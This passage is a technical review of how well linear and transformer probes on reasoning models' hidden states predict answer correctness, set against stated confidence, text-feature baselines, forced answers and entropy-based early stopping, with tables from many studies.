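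| Ministral-3-8B | EntityQuestions | 0.207 | 0.627 | 0.043 | 0.734 | 0.902 | 0.564 | 0.095 |
| Ministral-3-8B | NQ-open | 0.370 | 0.513 | 0.106 | 0.643 | 0.816 | 0.490 | 0.186 |

On SimpleQA, where Ministral gets only 6% of its answers right, the AUROC is 0.628 for the probe and 0.531 for stated confidence. Both models are badly overconfident, especially on harder questions.

The EntityQuestions result is the most impressive because the probe stays calibrated even though Qwen's accuracy drops from 73% on TriviaQA to 27%, whereas Zhang and colleagues' MATH probe lost its calibration on the harder AIME problems. Xi and colleagues may have been somewhat lucky in their choice of probe settings. They examined 40 settings that did about equally well on the TriviaQA validation data, and the worst had an ECE of 0.079 on EntityQuestions, 0.164 on NQ-open and 0.132 on SimpleQA. Even these errors are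 far below those of Qwen's stated confidence.

The probe does less well on SimpleQA. It ranks Qwen's answers better than chance, but its Brier score of 0.076 is worse than the 0.062 from giving every answer a 6.6% probability of being correct.

The comparison with stated confidence is also somewhat uneven, because the probe was trained on thousands of graded answers and the stated scores weren't. Xi and colleagues gave the stated scores a similar advantage by fitting a curve that maps them to observed accuracy on TriviaQA. On new TriviaQA questions, this lowered Qwen's ECE from 0.178 to 0.013, about the same as the probe's. On the other three datasets, the stated scores still had an average ECE of 0.274 after rescaling, compared with about 0.06 for the probe. Rescaling also can't improve how the scores rank answers. The probe therefore still has better ranking, and it stays better calibrated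 on other factual questions.

The probe's calibration doesn't carry over to mathematics. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, the TriviaQA probe for Qwen ranks answers well, with an AUROC of 0.864 against 0.638 for stated confidence. But its ECE is 0.398, and since 94% of the scored answers are correct, most of its scores must be far too low. Xi and colleagues attribute this to the change in accuracy from 73% to 94%. That can't be the whole explanation, because the probe handled a much larger change on EntityQuestions. Another cause may be that rechecking and changing methods, which are routine in mathematics, resemble the uncertainty that precedes a wrong answer to a trivia question. Stated confidence has an ECE of only 0.045, but that is because the model is nearly always confident and, on these problems, nearly always right.

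### Telling questions apart and telling answers apart

A high AUROC on a pool of questions can be misleading, because a score can reach it without separating correct from incorrect answers to the same question. Suppose a model answers questions A and B ten times each, and gets A right nine times and B right once. A score that only tells the two questions apart gives 0.9 to every answer to A and 0.1 to every answer to B. There are 100 ways to pair a correct answer with an incorrect one. The correct answer scores higher in 81 of these pairs, ties in 18 and scores lower in one. Counting each tie as half gives an AUROC of 0.90.

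| Correct answer from | Incorrect answer from | Pairs | Pairs ranked correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | B | 81 | 81 |
| A | A | 9 | 4.5 |
| B | B | 9 | 4.5 |
| B | A | 1 | 0 |

The pooled AUROC is 90/100, or 0.90, and the score is perfectly calibrated. But the score doesn't distinguish right answers to question A from wrong ones. *Within-question AUROC* measures this by comparing only answers to the same question, and here it is 0.50. The score could be computed from the question alone, before the model has done any reasoning.

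Xi and colleagues calculated the within-question AUROC for every question that had both right and wrong answers among its ten samples. These are the results for Qwen. "Answer frequency" is a score based on how often the same answer appears among the ten samples.

| Questions | Probe, pooled | Probe, within question | Answer frequency, within question | Stated confidence, within question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
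| TriviaQA | 0.948 | 0.743 | 0.706 | 0.639 |
| EntityQuestions | 0.913 | 0.700 | 0.683 | 0.601 |
| NQ-open | 0.826 | 0.587 | 0.610 | 0.558 |
| SimpleQA | 0.705 | 0.561 | 0.512 | 0.576 |

Across all four datasets, the probe's within-question AUROC is 0.650 for Qwen and 0.637 for Ministral. For Ministral, answer frequency does better, at 0.669. Most of the pooled score therefore comes from separating questions the model can answer from questions it can't. Qwen gave both right and wrong answers to only 266 of the 1,000 TriviaQA questions, so most pairs in the pooled calculation compare answers to different questions.

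This is also why the probe is poor at selecting answers. With 32 samples per TriviaQA question, choosing the Qwen answer that the probe scores highest gives 77.8% accuracy, and choosing the most common answer gives 77.1%. A perfect selector would reach 87.9%, the share of questions for which at least one of the 32 answers is right. On NQ-open, choosing the most common answer is more accurate than using the probe, at 49.2% against 45.8%.

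A probe can also give fairly high scores to errors that a model makes consistently. Xi and colleagues trained a new probe for MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and gave Qwen each multiple-choice question with the options in four different orders. When Qwen chose the right option in every order, the probe's average score was 0.91. When it chose the same wrong option in every order, the average was 0.67, and the model's stated confidence was 0.89. Anyone relying on the probe would still accept most of these errors.

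A score that mainly distinguishes between questions is weak evidence that the model gathers its reasoning at the end of the trace. Training another probe on the model's state at the end of the prompt would test this directly, but Xi and colleagues don't report doing so. *How Reliable are Confidence Estimators for Large Reasoning Models?* (2026) includes such a probe among its baselines.

Still, a within-question AUROC of 0.65 is well above chance. Each comparison is between traces for the same question, so the signal must come from something that differs between the traces, whether that is the visible text or a computation the text doesn't show. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) reports a similar pattern in a model that runs its layers repeatedly. Surface features predict correctness across questions about as well as hidden states do, but a signal remains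 between two answers to the same question.

### Training the model to state the probe's score

Running a probe requires access to a model's hidden states, which companies rarely give users. Xi and colleagues therefore used the probe to teach a model to state better confidence scores, a method they call probe-guided self-distillation (Probe-SD).

The researchers sampled 20 responses from the reasoning model for each of 15,000 TriviaQA questions and scored them with the probe. They then replaced the confidence number in a response with the probe's score, both after the final answer and wherever it appeared in the trace. In one example, Qwen was asked for the first British city to be a European City of Culture and answered York, with a confidence of 85. The right answer is Glasgow. The probe's score was 0.665, so they changed 85 to 66 and left the wrong answer in place.

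Changing only the numbers can produce a response with the word "definitely" beside a score of 35, so a second language model, Gemma 4, rated whether the wording of each response fit its new score. The researchers kept at most one response per question, then fine-tuned the base version of the model, which had not yet been trained to reason, on 10,000 of these responses.

The table compares the stated confidence of Qwen models after different kinds of training. The last three columns are averages over EntityQuestions, NQ-open and SimpleQA.

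| Stated confidence | TriviaQA ECE | ECE, other sets | AUROC, other sets | Brier, other sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.178 | 0.542 | 0.715 | 0.468 |
| Fine-tuned, scores left unchanged | 0.159 | 0.522 | 0.723 | 0.446 |
| Fine-tuned on the share of correct samples | 0.093 | 0.227 | 0.747 | 0.220 |
| ConfTuner | 0.048 | 0.125 | 0.815 | 0.136 |
| Probe-SD | 0.024 | 0.113 | 0.783 | 0.147 |
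| Probe-SD with question averages | 0.012 | 0.099 | 0.785 | 0.141 |

Fine-tuning without changing the scores barely helps, so the improvement comes from the probe's numbers. Ministral improves in the same way, with its ECE on the other three datasets falling from 0.634 to 0.140. The variant in the last row gives every response to a question the probe's average score for that question. This discards any information about which response is right, yet it lowers the ECE further, to 0.089 for Ministral. That fits the within-question results, since the small differences between responses to the same question are mostly noise.

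The probe's scores make better training labels than the share of a question's 20 samples that were correct, even though that share is more accurate. In a test with ten samples per question, the share had a root-mean-square error of 0.077 against Qwen's true accuracy, compared with 0.187 for the probe's average. Xi and colleagues suggest that the new model can learn the probe's scores because they depend on information in the hidden states, whereas some of the variation in true accuracy isn't reflected there and the model can only memorize it. Consistent with this, models fit the training labels more closely when the labels follow the probe's ranking. Most of the benefit comes from questions the model never answers correctly, where it learns to give low scores. The evidence is suggestive, but the new model starts from a different checkpoint than the one the probe read, and the researchers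 ran the experiment only on Qwen.

ConfTuner, an earlier method, trains the final confidence number directly on whether answers were correct and needs no probe. Outside TriviaQA, it has the best ranking and Brier score in the table, although Probe-SD has the lower ECE. But when a ConfTuner response also mentions a confidence in the trace, that number differs from the final score by more than 20 points in 28% of cases, compared with 0.1% for Probe-SD.

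### Before and after the work

If reasoning produces information about correctness, a probe should do better after the model has solved the problem than before. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (Kale, 2026) tests this on five open instruction-tuned models with factual, logical and mathematical questions. The model first estimates its chance of solving a problem, then solves it, then estimates the chance that its answer is right. Linear probes read the model's internal state at the last token of each confidence prompt. That token is not an end-of-thinking tag, and because the prompt has just asked about confidence, the state may reflect a computation that an ordinary answer wouldn't involve.

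| Questions | AUROC before solving | AUROC before solving, distilled | AUROC after solving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual | 0.696 | 0.731 | 0.756 |
| Logical | 0.628 | 0.696 | 0.722 |
| Mathematical | 0.634 | 0.652 | 0.668 |

Probes do better after the model has solved the problem in all three areas, but the gain is modest and is smallest in mathematics, even though the working should matter most there. The mathematics scores are also lower than those Zhang and colleagues obtained on MATH. Kale trained each probe on only about 1,000 examples, compressed the states to 128 dimensions and balanced the data so that neither right nor wrong answers made up more than 65%.

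The middle column comes from what Kale calls *future confidence distillation*. A second predictor reads the state before solving, but it is trained to predict the later probe's score rather than whether the answer was right. Kale reports that this recovers 66%, 59% and 32% of the gap in AUROC for the three areas. The averages in the table imply 58%, 72% and 53%, so the reported figures may be averages of the individual models' ratios.

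Kale presents this as a way to anticipate confidence with little compute. The distilled predictor reads only states from before the model starts solving, so it can't use anything the solution later reveals. Its improvement over the first column therefore means that the original early probe missed information that was already there, probably because right-or-wrong labels are noisy and the training sets were small. Only the remaining gap, between the last two columns, could reflect information added by solving the problem, and better training may close some of it.

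Forecasting is a more extreme case. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026) studies Eternis-Forecaster 8B, a version of Qwen3-8B that its developers trained with reinforcement learning to predict news events. The model reads a question and usually some news articles, reasons, and gives an answer with a probability. On 302 test questions with ten responses each, the probe has an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.044, compared with 0.093 for the stated probability. When the model states a probability of about 0.93, it is right only 70% of the time.

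This probe does not read a single token. It covers everything from the prompt to the end-of-thinking tag at layer 21 of 36. For each token it makes two different 64-number summaries of the hidden state, multiplies every number in one by every number in the other, and averages the products over all tokens:

φ(X) = (1/N) (XL)ᵀ(XR)

X holds the N hidden states, and L and R are learned matrices. A final linear step turns the result into a probability. A good score from this probe gives little information about the tag, because the tag is one of hundreds or thousands of tokens in the average.

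The probe is better calibrated than the stated probability, but the two rank responses about equally well, with AUROCs of 0.756 and 0.758. Simply rescaling the stated probabilities might therefore have closed much of the calibration gap on these questions, as it did for Qwen on TriviaQA. Probes that use only the prompt, before any reasoning, already reach about 0.76. Such a probe gives all ten responses to a question the same score, so its within-question AUROC is exactly 0.50, as in the example with questions A and B. Sarfati and colleagues find that scores tend to improve as the probe covers more of the trace, but most of the signal is already present at the end of the prompt.

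Probes have a larger advantage over stated confidence on similar questions in two general-purpose models from Zhipu AI. For GLM-4.7-Flash, the ECE is 0.054 for the probe and 0.287 for stated confidence. For GLM-4.5-Air, the values are 0.102 and 0.255. The probes' AUROC is also about 0.1 higher. However, many GLM-4.7-Flash traces contain a draft of the answer. Among the 423 responses without one, the probe's lead shrinks to 0.055, with a confidence interval that includes zero.

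### What stated confidence can do

These comparisons make verbalized confidence look worse than it has to be. Yoon, Kim and colleagues found in *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (2025) that slow thinking improves it. That makes sense if the model writes out alternatives and doubts about its own steps, because it can then base its stated confidence on that text. Xi and colleagues describe the effect more modestly, as softening the overconfidence. The effect may also depend on the task. The 32-billion-parameter Eternis forecaster gives nearly the same confidence with and without reasoning (rank correlation 0.90 across the test questions).

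For closed models, stated confidence is often the only option, and asking for it after the model has answered can help a lot. Kale asked Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 for their confidence before and after solving. On mathematics, Claude's AUROC rose from 0.50 to 0.79, and its ECE fell from 0.19 to 0.11. GPT-5.4's AUROC rose only from 0.72 to 0.75, and its ECE after solving was still poor at 0.32. On logic questions, Claude's AUROC fell from 0.77 to 0.70.

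Training can also improve stated confidence. Ordinary reinforcement learning rewards a lucky guess as much as a well-founded answer, so it doesn't encourage the model to report doubt. Adding a Brier score to the reward penalizes a wrong answer more when the model states high confidence. Xi and colleagues tried this on Qwen3-14B, and average stated confidence stayed between 0.91 and 0.93 throughout their longest run. They had tuned the method only lightly and don't treat this as evidence against it. The researchers who introduced the method report an ECE of 0.06 on TriviaQA with a model trained on other questions.

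*Process Supervision of Confidence Margin for Calibrated LLM Reasoning* (2026) uses a probe during training. The researchers cut traces at several points, append an end-of-thinking tag and have the model answer several times from each cut. They train a small probe on the final-layer state at the end of each partial trace to predict what share of the answers are correct. The training procedure can then use confidence estimates from partway through the reasoning, instead of scoring the whole trace with a single number at the end.

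Sarfati and colleagues made the most direct comparison between a probe and a model trained to state its confidence well. They trained Qwen3-8B with their reproduction of DCPO, a 2026 method that optimizes the reasoning tokens and the confidence tokens separately. They tested the model on competition mathematics with its thinking mode off and placed the probe just before the boxed answer. After rescaling, stated confidence had an ECE of 0.125, slightly better than the probe's 0.143. The probe was better at ranking, with an AUROC of 0.929, compared with 0.865 for the best alternative, a score based on the probabilities of the tokens the model wrote.

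## What the end position adds to the question, the length and the visible text

The question, the length of the trace and its wording can each help predict whether an answer is right. To measure what the late hidden state adds, researchers have to compare a predictor that uses everything except that state with one that uses the state as well.

### Before the reasoning starts

Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, read the hidden state at the last token of the question, before the model generates anything. They tested six open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They average the states for questions the model goes on to answer correctly (μ₁) and for questions it gets wrong (μ₀), and they score a new state h by its position along the line between the two averages:

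score(h) = (h − μ)·w / ‖w‖, where w = μ₁ − μ₀ and μ = (μ₁ + μ₀)/2

This probe was trained on TriviaQA. On new TriviaQA questions, its AUROC is 0.73 to 0.83, depending on the model. A comparison classifier that gets only a text embedding of the question, and no hidden state, reaches 0.76 to 0.85 and beats the probe for five of the six models. The probe beats the classifier when the topic changes to which country a city is in, reaching 0.73 to 0.88 against 0.66 to 0.71.

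The trivia-trained probe scores only 0.50 to 0.60 on GSM8K but 0.78 to 0.86 on simple sums such as 5 plus 2, and probes trained on GSM8K itself do reasonably well on GSM8K. The paper's conclusion from the low GSM8K scores, that models represent factual and arithmetic correctness differently, is therefore too broad. The models got only 11% to 44% of the GSM8K problems right, so they probably wrote little working.

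Afzal, Chechik and colleagues (2025), in *Knowing Before Saying*, trained their probe on mathematics from the start and followed its accuracy through the solution. The models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B, are not reasoning models but solved the problems step by step. The problems come from AQuA (multiple-choice algebra), an olympiad collection and cn-k12 (Chinese school exercises). Half the solutions in each set are correct, so guessing gives 50% accuracy. For comparison, the researchers trained BERT, an older and much smaller language model, to make the same prediction from the text. The table gives accuracy in percent.

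| Model and problems | Probe, before solving | Probe, full solution | BERT, before solving | BERT, full solution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, AQuA | 60.0 | 69.4 | 53.5 | 50.6 |
| Llama, olympiad | 76.4 | 75.9 | 69.1 | 66.9 |
| Llama, cn-k12 | 69.1 | 70.9 | 66.2 | 62.4 |
| Mistral, AQuA | 64.7 | 80.2 | 60.1 | 71.8 |
| Mistral, olympiad | 71.8 | 75.9 | 68.8 | 69.6 |
| Mistral, cn-k12 | 67.1 | 71.4 | 65.5 | 68.5 |

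On datasets other than AQuA, probing after the whole solution rather than after the question alone raises accuracy by at most 4.3 points. The largest gain, for Mistral on AQuA, comes almost entirely in the last tenth of the solution. Afzal and colleagues noticed that Mistral's wrong AQuA solutions often include a remark that the answer options look mistaken. This remark is also in the text given to BERT, whose accuracy rises too.

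The probe beats BERT in every row, but BERT is a weak baseline. On Llama's AQuA solutions, BERT gets slightly worse as it is given more of the solution, and ends up at chance. Because BERT can't follow algebra, its performance is a poor measure of how much the algebra reveals.

### After the first few reasoning tokens

David (2025), in *Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models*, ran a similar test on a reasoning model, Qwen3-8B, with 750 easy and 750 hard MATH problems. After only four reasoning tokens, a linear probe on the final layer predicted the outcome with an AUROC of 0.84. The length of the text so far and the model's uncertainty about the next token together reached an AUROC of at most 0.59.

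Four tokens hold little more than "Okay, so I", so this probe relies mostly on the question. The two difficulty groups also make the task easier. Qwen3-8B solved 85% of the easy problems and 32% of the hard ones, so a score based only on a problem's group would have an AUROC of 0.77. Within the groups, the probe's AUROC is 0.77 for easy problems and 0.72 for hard ones, so it detects more than the group, though some of that may be finer differences in difficulty.

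The labels are also a concern because David limited each response to 512 tokens. About 620 of the 1,500 answers were wrong, and 566 traces were still running at the limit, so many failures may be unfinished traces. If so, the early probe could be predicting length. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, by Jan Kirin, documents this problem on GSM8K, where 61% of answers were counted as correct with a 224-token limit and 94% of usable answers were with a 448-token limit.

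David's probe seems to get worse later in the trace, but any comparison of early and late positions has to account for which traces are still running. Suppose a model gets 90 of 100 easy problems right in about 200 tokens each, and 30 of 100 hard problems right in about 600 tokens each. A probe that detects only difficulty has an AUROC of 0.81 at token 100. By token 400 only the hard problems remain, so the same probe has an AUROC of 0.50, even though the hidden states have lost no information. In David's data, the sample shrinks from 1,500 traces to 566 and hard questions make up more of it, but within each difficulty group the probe's performance stays roughly level.

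At the natural tag, the same effect can make a probe score higher than at token 400, even if the model gathers no information at the tag. The probe reads every trace at its own end, so the sample again includes the easy problems, and the tag's position also carries information about the trace's length. A fair comparison uses the same traces at both positions.

### Eleven features of the text

Subhnil and colleagues made the largest comparison of this kind. They ran Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B in thinking mode on 35,854 hard mathematics problems, usually four times per problem. They asked whether a probe adds much information beyond the text, and whether it can be used to identify why a trace failed.

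To label the failures, they restarted the model from various points in each wrong trace, usually eight times per point, and counted how often it reached the right answer. They call these restarts *rollouts*. The best reachable value at a step is the highest success rate at that step or any later one in the same trace. Here is an invented trace with five steps, where step 0 is the bare question:

| After step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
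|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct rollouts out of 8 | 5 | 4 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Best reachable value | 0.63 | 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0 | 0 |

The trace becomes unrecoverable when the best reachable value first falls to 0.1 or below, which happens here at step 4. The zero at step 2 doesn't count, because the trace recovers at step 3.

This gives three types of failure. In a *capability gap*, the value is at or below 0.1 from the start, so the model almost never solves the problem. In a *single-step failure* (PIT in the paper), the trace starts recoverable and one step makes it unrecoverable, as in the table. In a *near miss*, the value stays above 0.1 to the end, so another attempt from the last step could still have succeeded. For the 8B model, about 53% of wrong traces are capability gaps, 38% are single-step failures and 9% are near misses.

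The main probe, called the confidence probe, is a small transformer with about 15 to 17 million parameters. It uses the hidden states from two middle-to-late layers at each step so far to predict whether the final answer will be right. The researchers compare it with a classifier that uses eleven features of the text and no hidden states. These features include how often the model verifies or backtracks, where the final answer appears, and the number and length of sentences.

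| Predictor of the final answer | AUROC, 4B | AUROC, 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence probe | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| Eleven text features | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| Confidence probe after removing length, difficulty and three other variables | 0.73 | 0.72 |

The probe's AUROC is about 0.035 higher than that of the eleven text features for both models. The researchers had decided beforehand that only a lead of at least 0.05 would count as evidence that the probe used information in the hidden states, so this lead was too small. It is still statistically significant, with a confidence interval well above zero. Adding the probe's score to the text features raises the AUROC to about 0.815 for both models, hardly more than the probe achieves alone. The probe therefore seems to capture nearly all the predictive information in the text features, plus a little more.

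An error makes the result harder to apply to the end of the trace. Because of how the researchers padded the text in each batch, they read the hidden states up to 512 tokens too early, so for about half the traces the reading for the final step comes from an earlier step. A correct reading might have given the probe a larger lead.

### Which failures the probe misses

A failed trace counts as missed if the probe gives it a probability of at least 0.5 at the final step. For the 8B model, the confidence probe misses 81% of single-step failures, 80% of capability gaps and 47% of near misses. Even a calibrated probe should have high miss rates on these traces, since 83% of all traces are correct and few scores fall below 0.5. The difference between the failure types is more informative. The probe scores a randomly chosen single-step failure higher than a randomly chosen near miss 76% of the time,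 so it is more confident in the traces that could not be rescued.

After the researchers controlled for length, difficulty and the initial chance of success, the 8B probe still missed single-step failures 12.5 percentage points more often. For the 4B model the difference was 3.7 points, below the 8 points they had set as the smallest effect worth counting.

One plausible reason is that a near miss ends while the reasoning is still unsettled, and the text or the hidden states reflect that. A trace that went wrong earlier often contains a tidy derivation of the wrong answer by the end. If so, the probe is partly detecting whether the reasoning has settled. A second probe, trained on the rollout success rates of wrong traces, uses the same hidden states but reverses the order, scoring the single-step failure higher only 40% of the time. The two probes differ in several other ways, but the states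 clearly contain enough information to support either ranking.

Finding the failing step proved harder still. Failing steps tend to come late, at a median of 70% of the way through the trace for the 4B model and 75% for the 8B model. Subhnil and colleagues therefore compared their probes with a rule that looks only at length:

predicted step = round(f × (L − 1))

The rule uses L, the number of steps, and f, a fraction fitted on other traces. For the 4B model, it lands within two steps of the failing step in 46.9% of cases. A probe trained to find that step is as close in 46.3% of cases on average, and doesn't beat the rule in any of ten runs. An average of five such probes does slightly better than the rule under one training setting. For the 8B model, the one probe tested scores 42.9%, compared with 50.3% for the rule.

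The labels may partly explain the failure, because they come from a handful of rollouts at roughly every second step. As with any failed probe, the model may also contain information that the probe didn't find. In a separate test, the researchers tried to distinguish capability gaps from single-step failures using one completed wrong trace per problem. For the 8B model, a classifier on the hidden states had an AUROC of 0.65, while the best baseline without hidden states had 0.67. The same classifier reached 0.72 when it used a much larger set of sparse features that a fixed network computes from the model's internal activity, so the classifier on the hidden states had missed information that could be found in the model another way.

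### Forty-eight tokens into a logic problem

Depending on the baseline, the results of Kirin's study either strongly support using hidden states or count against it. Kirin tested Ouro-RLTT, a model with 2.6 billion parameters that runs its 48 layers four times for each token. Each question gives a few facts and rules, and the model has to decide whether a statement is true, false or unknown.

Kirin first read the hidden states over the text before the final-answer line, a cutoff at roughly the same place as the end-of-thinking tag. On 599 new questions, the hidden states gave an AUROC of 0.78, compared with 0.69 for length and token confidence (the probability the model assigned to the tokens it wrote). But in an earlier set, 56% of answers already contained the correct conclusion before the cutoff, so the probe could have been checking an answer in the text instead of predicting one.

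Kirin then moved the cut to 48 tokens into the reasoning and kept only responses that had not yet stated an answer. These are the AUROC values for several predictors on the same responses:

| Predictor | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Token confidence | 0.515 |
| TF-IDF classifier on the prompt and the 48 tokens | 0.641 |
| Length of the prompt and of the required proof | 0.686 |
| Probe on the hidden states | 0.758 |
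| DeBERTa, a language model fine-tuned to read the same text | 0.770 |

The headline comparison, 0.758 against 0.515, uses the weakest baseline in the table. The probe also clearly beats TF-IDF, a simple way to represent a text by its words, with more weight on words that are rare elsewhere. But it scores about the same as the fine-tuned reader. The test has only 45 wrong answers, so the small differences mean little.

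To check the role of difficulty, Kirin generated 1,164 more questions and fixed the analysis in advance. The baseline now included token confidence and six facts about each question, including the correct option. The baseline reached 0.681, the hidden states 0.683 and the two together 0.734. The increase of 0.053 over the baseline has a confidence interval that just includes zero.

When two answers are to the same question, so difficulty can't help, the probe ranks the correct one higher in 74% of 73 pairs. TF-IDF does so in 75%. Both seem to be detecting how early the model commits to an answer. In 78% of a larger set of pairs, the model commits to the wrong answer first, and the probe is right in 76% of those pairs but only 52% of the rest. Responses that will commit early apparently differ within their first 48 tokens, in their words as well as their hidden states.

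### The end of a correct solution

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *ROM*, found a much wider gap between hidden states and text. They identified the point where each of 61 traces on MATH problems first completes a correct solution. They then trained a linear probe on a late layer of Qwen3-8B to distinguish the 20 tokens just before that point from the 20 just after it.

| Predictor | Accuracy |
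|---|---|
| Hidden state | 85.9% |
| Position in the trace and response length | 50.3% |
| Hidden state after removing position | 86.4% |
| Single tokens and pairs of tokens | 63.4% |
| Hidden state after removing these tokens and pairs | 84.6% |
| Hidden state, with the boundary position taken from another trace | 48.5% |

The position control was almost bound to succeed, because the two groups of tokens are next to each other. The wording control is more informative, but "Therefore, the answer is" marks the end of any solution, so the probe might have learned to detect endings in general. Wang and colleagues therefore trained a probe to distinguish the ends of correct solutions from the ends of incorrect ones. It reaches an AUROC of 0.87, against 0.54 for the token classifier. Within 11 traces that contain a failed solution followed by a correct one, the probe reaches 0.85.

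This is the best evidence so far that a hidden state at the end of a solution contains more information about correctness than the nearby wording. The evidence is limited because only 29 of the 725 endings are incorrect. The probe also reads the 20 tokens after each ending, where the trace may already show a reaction to the answer. A classifier based on token pairs could easily miss such a reaction, and the researchers didn't try a fine-tuned reader like Kirin's.

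QwQ wrote all the traces and Qwen3-8B only processed them, so the probe shows how Qwen3-8B represents another model's solution. In effect, Qwen3-8B is a strong text reader in this experiment, and Qwen3-8B with the probe beats a weak text reader.

The text determines the hidden state, so a sufficiently capable reader of the text can always match a probe. This makes the whole comparison ambiguous. Word counts and token pairs test whether the probe depends on superficial cues. A fine-tuned language model, however, might match the probe either by finding the same cues or by checking the reasoning. Even if it does match, the probe may be reading a real computation of correctness inside the original model, but the score alone can't establish that.

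### Probes that recognize the dataset

Probes can also rely on where a question comes from. In *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3-14B 250 questions from each of three datasets, chosen to represent deductive, inductive and abductive reasoning. A linear probe on the last token of the prompt identified the type of reasoning with 100% accuracy. Another probe identified the dataset equally well, which was inevitable because each type came from exactly one dataset.

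The researchers then used regression to remove the dataset, the number of answer options and the response length from the hidden states. Accuracy fell to about 33.5%, which is chance, and they concluded that the separation comes entirely from format. But the dataset label and the reasoning label are identical in this design, so removing one removes the other, and accuracy would have fallen to chance even if the model did represent the type of reasoning. The experiment is still a useful warning, though it shows only that nobody can separate the two explanations with this data.

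Correctness probes have the same problem when researchers pool several datasets. In this study the model was right on 73% of the deductive questions, 94% of the inductive ones and 91% of the abductive ones. A score based only on which dataset a question came from would predict correctness with an AUROC of 0.69. Zhang and colleagues trained each probe on a single dataset, which avoids this problem, although one dataset can still contain distinct kinds of question.

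### Probes, word counts and language-model monitors

A language model can also make the prediction by reading the trace. In a 2026 post on the Alignment Forum, Ivanova, Tyagi and colleagues compared language models used this way with probes and TF-IDF on nine tasks. One task was to predict whether Qwen3-32B is about to write its end-of-thinking tag. The researchers generated 50 continuations of each partial trace. They labelled a case positive if the tag appeared 20 to 60 tokens later in at least 45 continuations, and negative if at least 45 ran for more than 200 tokens without it.

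This task has unusually good controls. Every partial trace stops just before the model states a final answer, so the negatives also look as if they are about to end. Positive and negative cases are equally common within each 500-token range of length, and nearly equally common for each question. All the probes reach an AUROC above 0.90, even when trained on non-mathematical tasks and tested on math puzzles. OpenAI's GPT-5.2, reading the text, reaches an AUROC of 0.60 to 0.62 at best when its settings come from similar puzzles. In nearly every case, it predicts that the model is about to stop.

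TF-IDF also far outperforms GPT-5.2 on this task, so GPT-5.2's failure doesn't show that the text lacks the signal. Across the seven main tasks, TF-IDF is one of the two best methods on unfamiliar data. A general-purpose monitor has to infer what an imminent ending looks like in Qwen's traces, whereas the classifiers were trained on labeled examples, in some cases thousands. The task also concerns when the model will stop, not whether its answer is right.

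In other cases both trained methods fail. *Computation, Not Memory* (2026) tests whether Qwen3-8B keeps track of which files are locked during a long series of commands. Probes on the last prompt token show no clear advantage over TF-IDF. Their accuracy is 92% to 96% just after a command changes a lock but only 55% to 70% five turns later. A short program that replays the commands recovers every lock, so the text contains all the information needed.

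Probes can be worthwhile even when the text holds the same information, because they cost little to run. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) reports probes that classify users' prompts more accurately than language models at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. Letting a language model decide the uncertain 8% of cases reduced the errors further. These results are a good reason to use a probe in a product, but they don't show whether the end-of-thinking tag holds a summary.

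### What a convincing result at the tag would need

Several of these studies run some of the necessary controls, but none runs all of them at the end-of-thinking tag. A convincing experiment would do the following:

1. Keep all traces of a question on the same side of the split between training and test data. When Subhnil and colleagues split by trace instead, 97.6% of test traces shared a problem with the training set, and one of their 4B effects more than doubled.
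2. Train the same kind of probe at the end of the question, at several points in the trace, at the last reasoning token and at the tag, using the same traces each time. Only a gain over the last reasoning token would be specific to the tag.
3. Give the baseline the question's difficulty, its dataset and the length of the trace, then measure what the hidden state adds. The method of combining them matters. In one of Kirin's early tests, compressing everything together left the simple features with 0.011% of the weight, so the combined probe had effectively ignored them.
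4. Train a capable language model on the same text, as well as a word-based classifier.
5. Compare correct and incorrect answers to the same question.
6. Report separately on traces that state the answer before the tag and traces that don't, and allow enough tokens for the model to finish.
7. Decide in advance how large an improvement would count, and calculate uncertainty over questions instead of individual traces.

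## Forced answers after an inserted tag

A researcher can find out what a model has worked out so far by making it answer, without training a probe. The researcher cuts the trace after step i, inserts the end-of-thinking tag, usually adds a few words such as "The final answer is", and reads what the model writes next. Repeating this after every step gives what *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* (2026) calls an answer trajectory. It runs from A₀, the answer with no reasoning, to Aₙ, the answer after the whole trace. In the train example, A₁ would probably be 105, and A₂ and A₃ would be 95.

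Sometimes A₀ already matches the answer the model reaches by reasoning. Sarfati and colleagues made the 32-billion-parameter Eternis forecaster answer immediately, and on 67% of test questions its answer matched the one it gave most often after reasoning. Reasoning raised accuracy by only 1.9 percentage points. On the most recent set of questions, the match rate fell to 56%.

Inserting any tag may affect the result, so a forced answer can differ from the one the model would have reached without the interruption.

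### Entropy after the tag

In *EAT*, Wang and colleagues use only the first token after the inserted tag. After each paragraph of the trace, they compute the entropy of the model's prediction for that token:

EAT = −Σ pₖ log pₖ

Here pₖ is the probability of token k, and the sum covers the whole vocabulary. The entropy is 0 if one token has probability 1, and log 2, or about 0.69, if two tokens each have probability 1/2. Computing it takes about as much compute as generating one extra token, much less than having the model write out answers.

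To see whether the entropy is informative, the researchers made the model answer 128 times from each cut. The entropy tended to fall and then level off at about the point where the share of correct answers stopped changing. Their stopping rule therefore waits for the entropy to stop moving. After each paragraph it updates a running mean M, then a running variance V:

M ← (1 − α)M + α·EAT

V ← (1 − α)V + α(EAT − M)²

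The setting α controls how quickly old values fade, and 0.1 to 0.2 works well. Both M and V start at zero, so after n paragraphs the rule divides V by 1 − (1 − α)ⁿ to correct for the low start. The model stops thinking when the corrected variance falls below a threshold δ.

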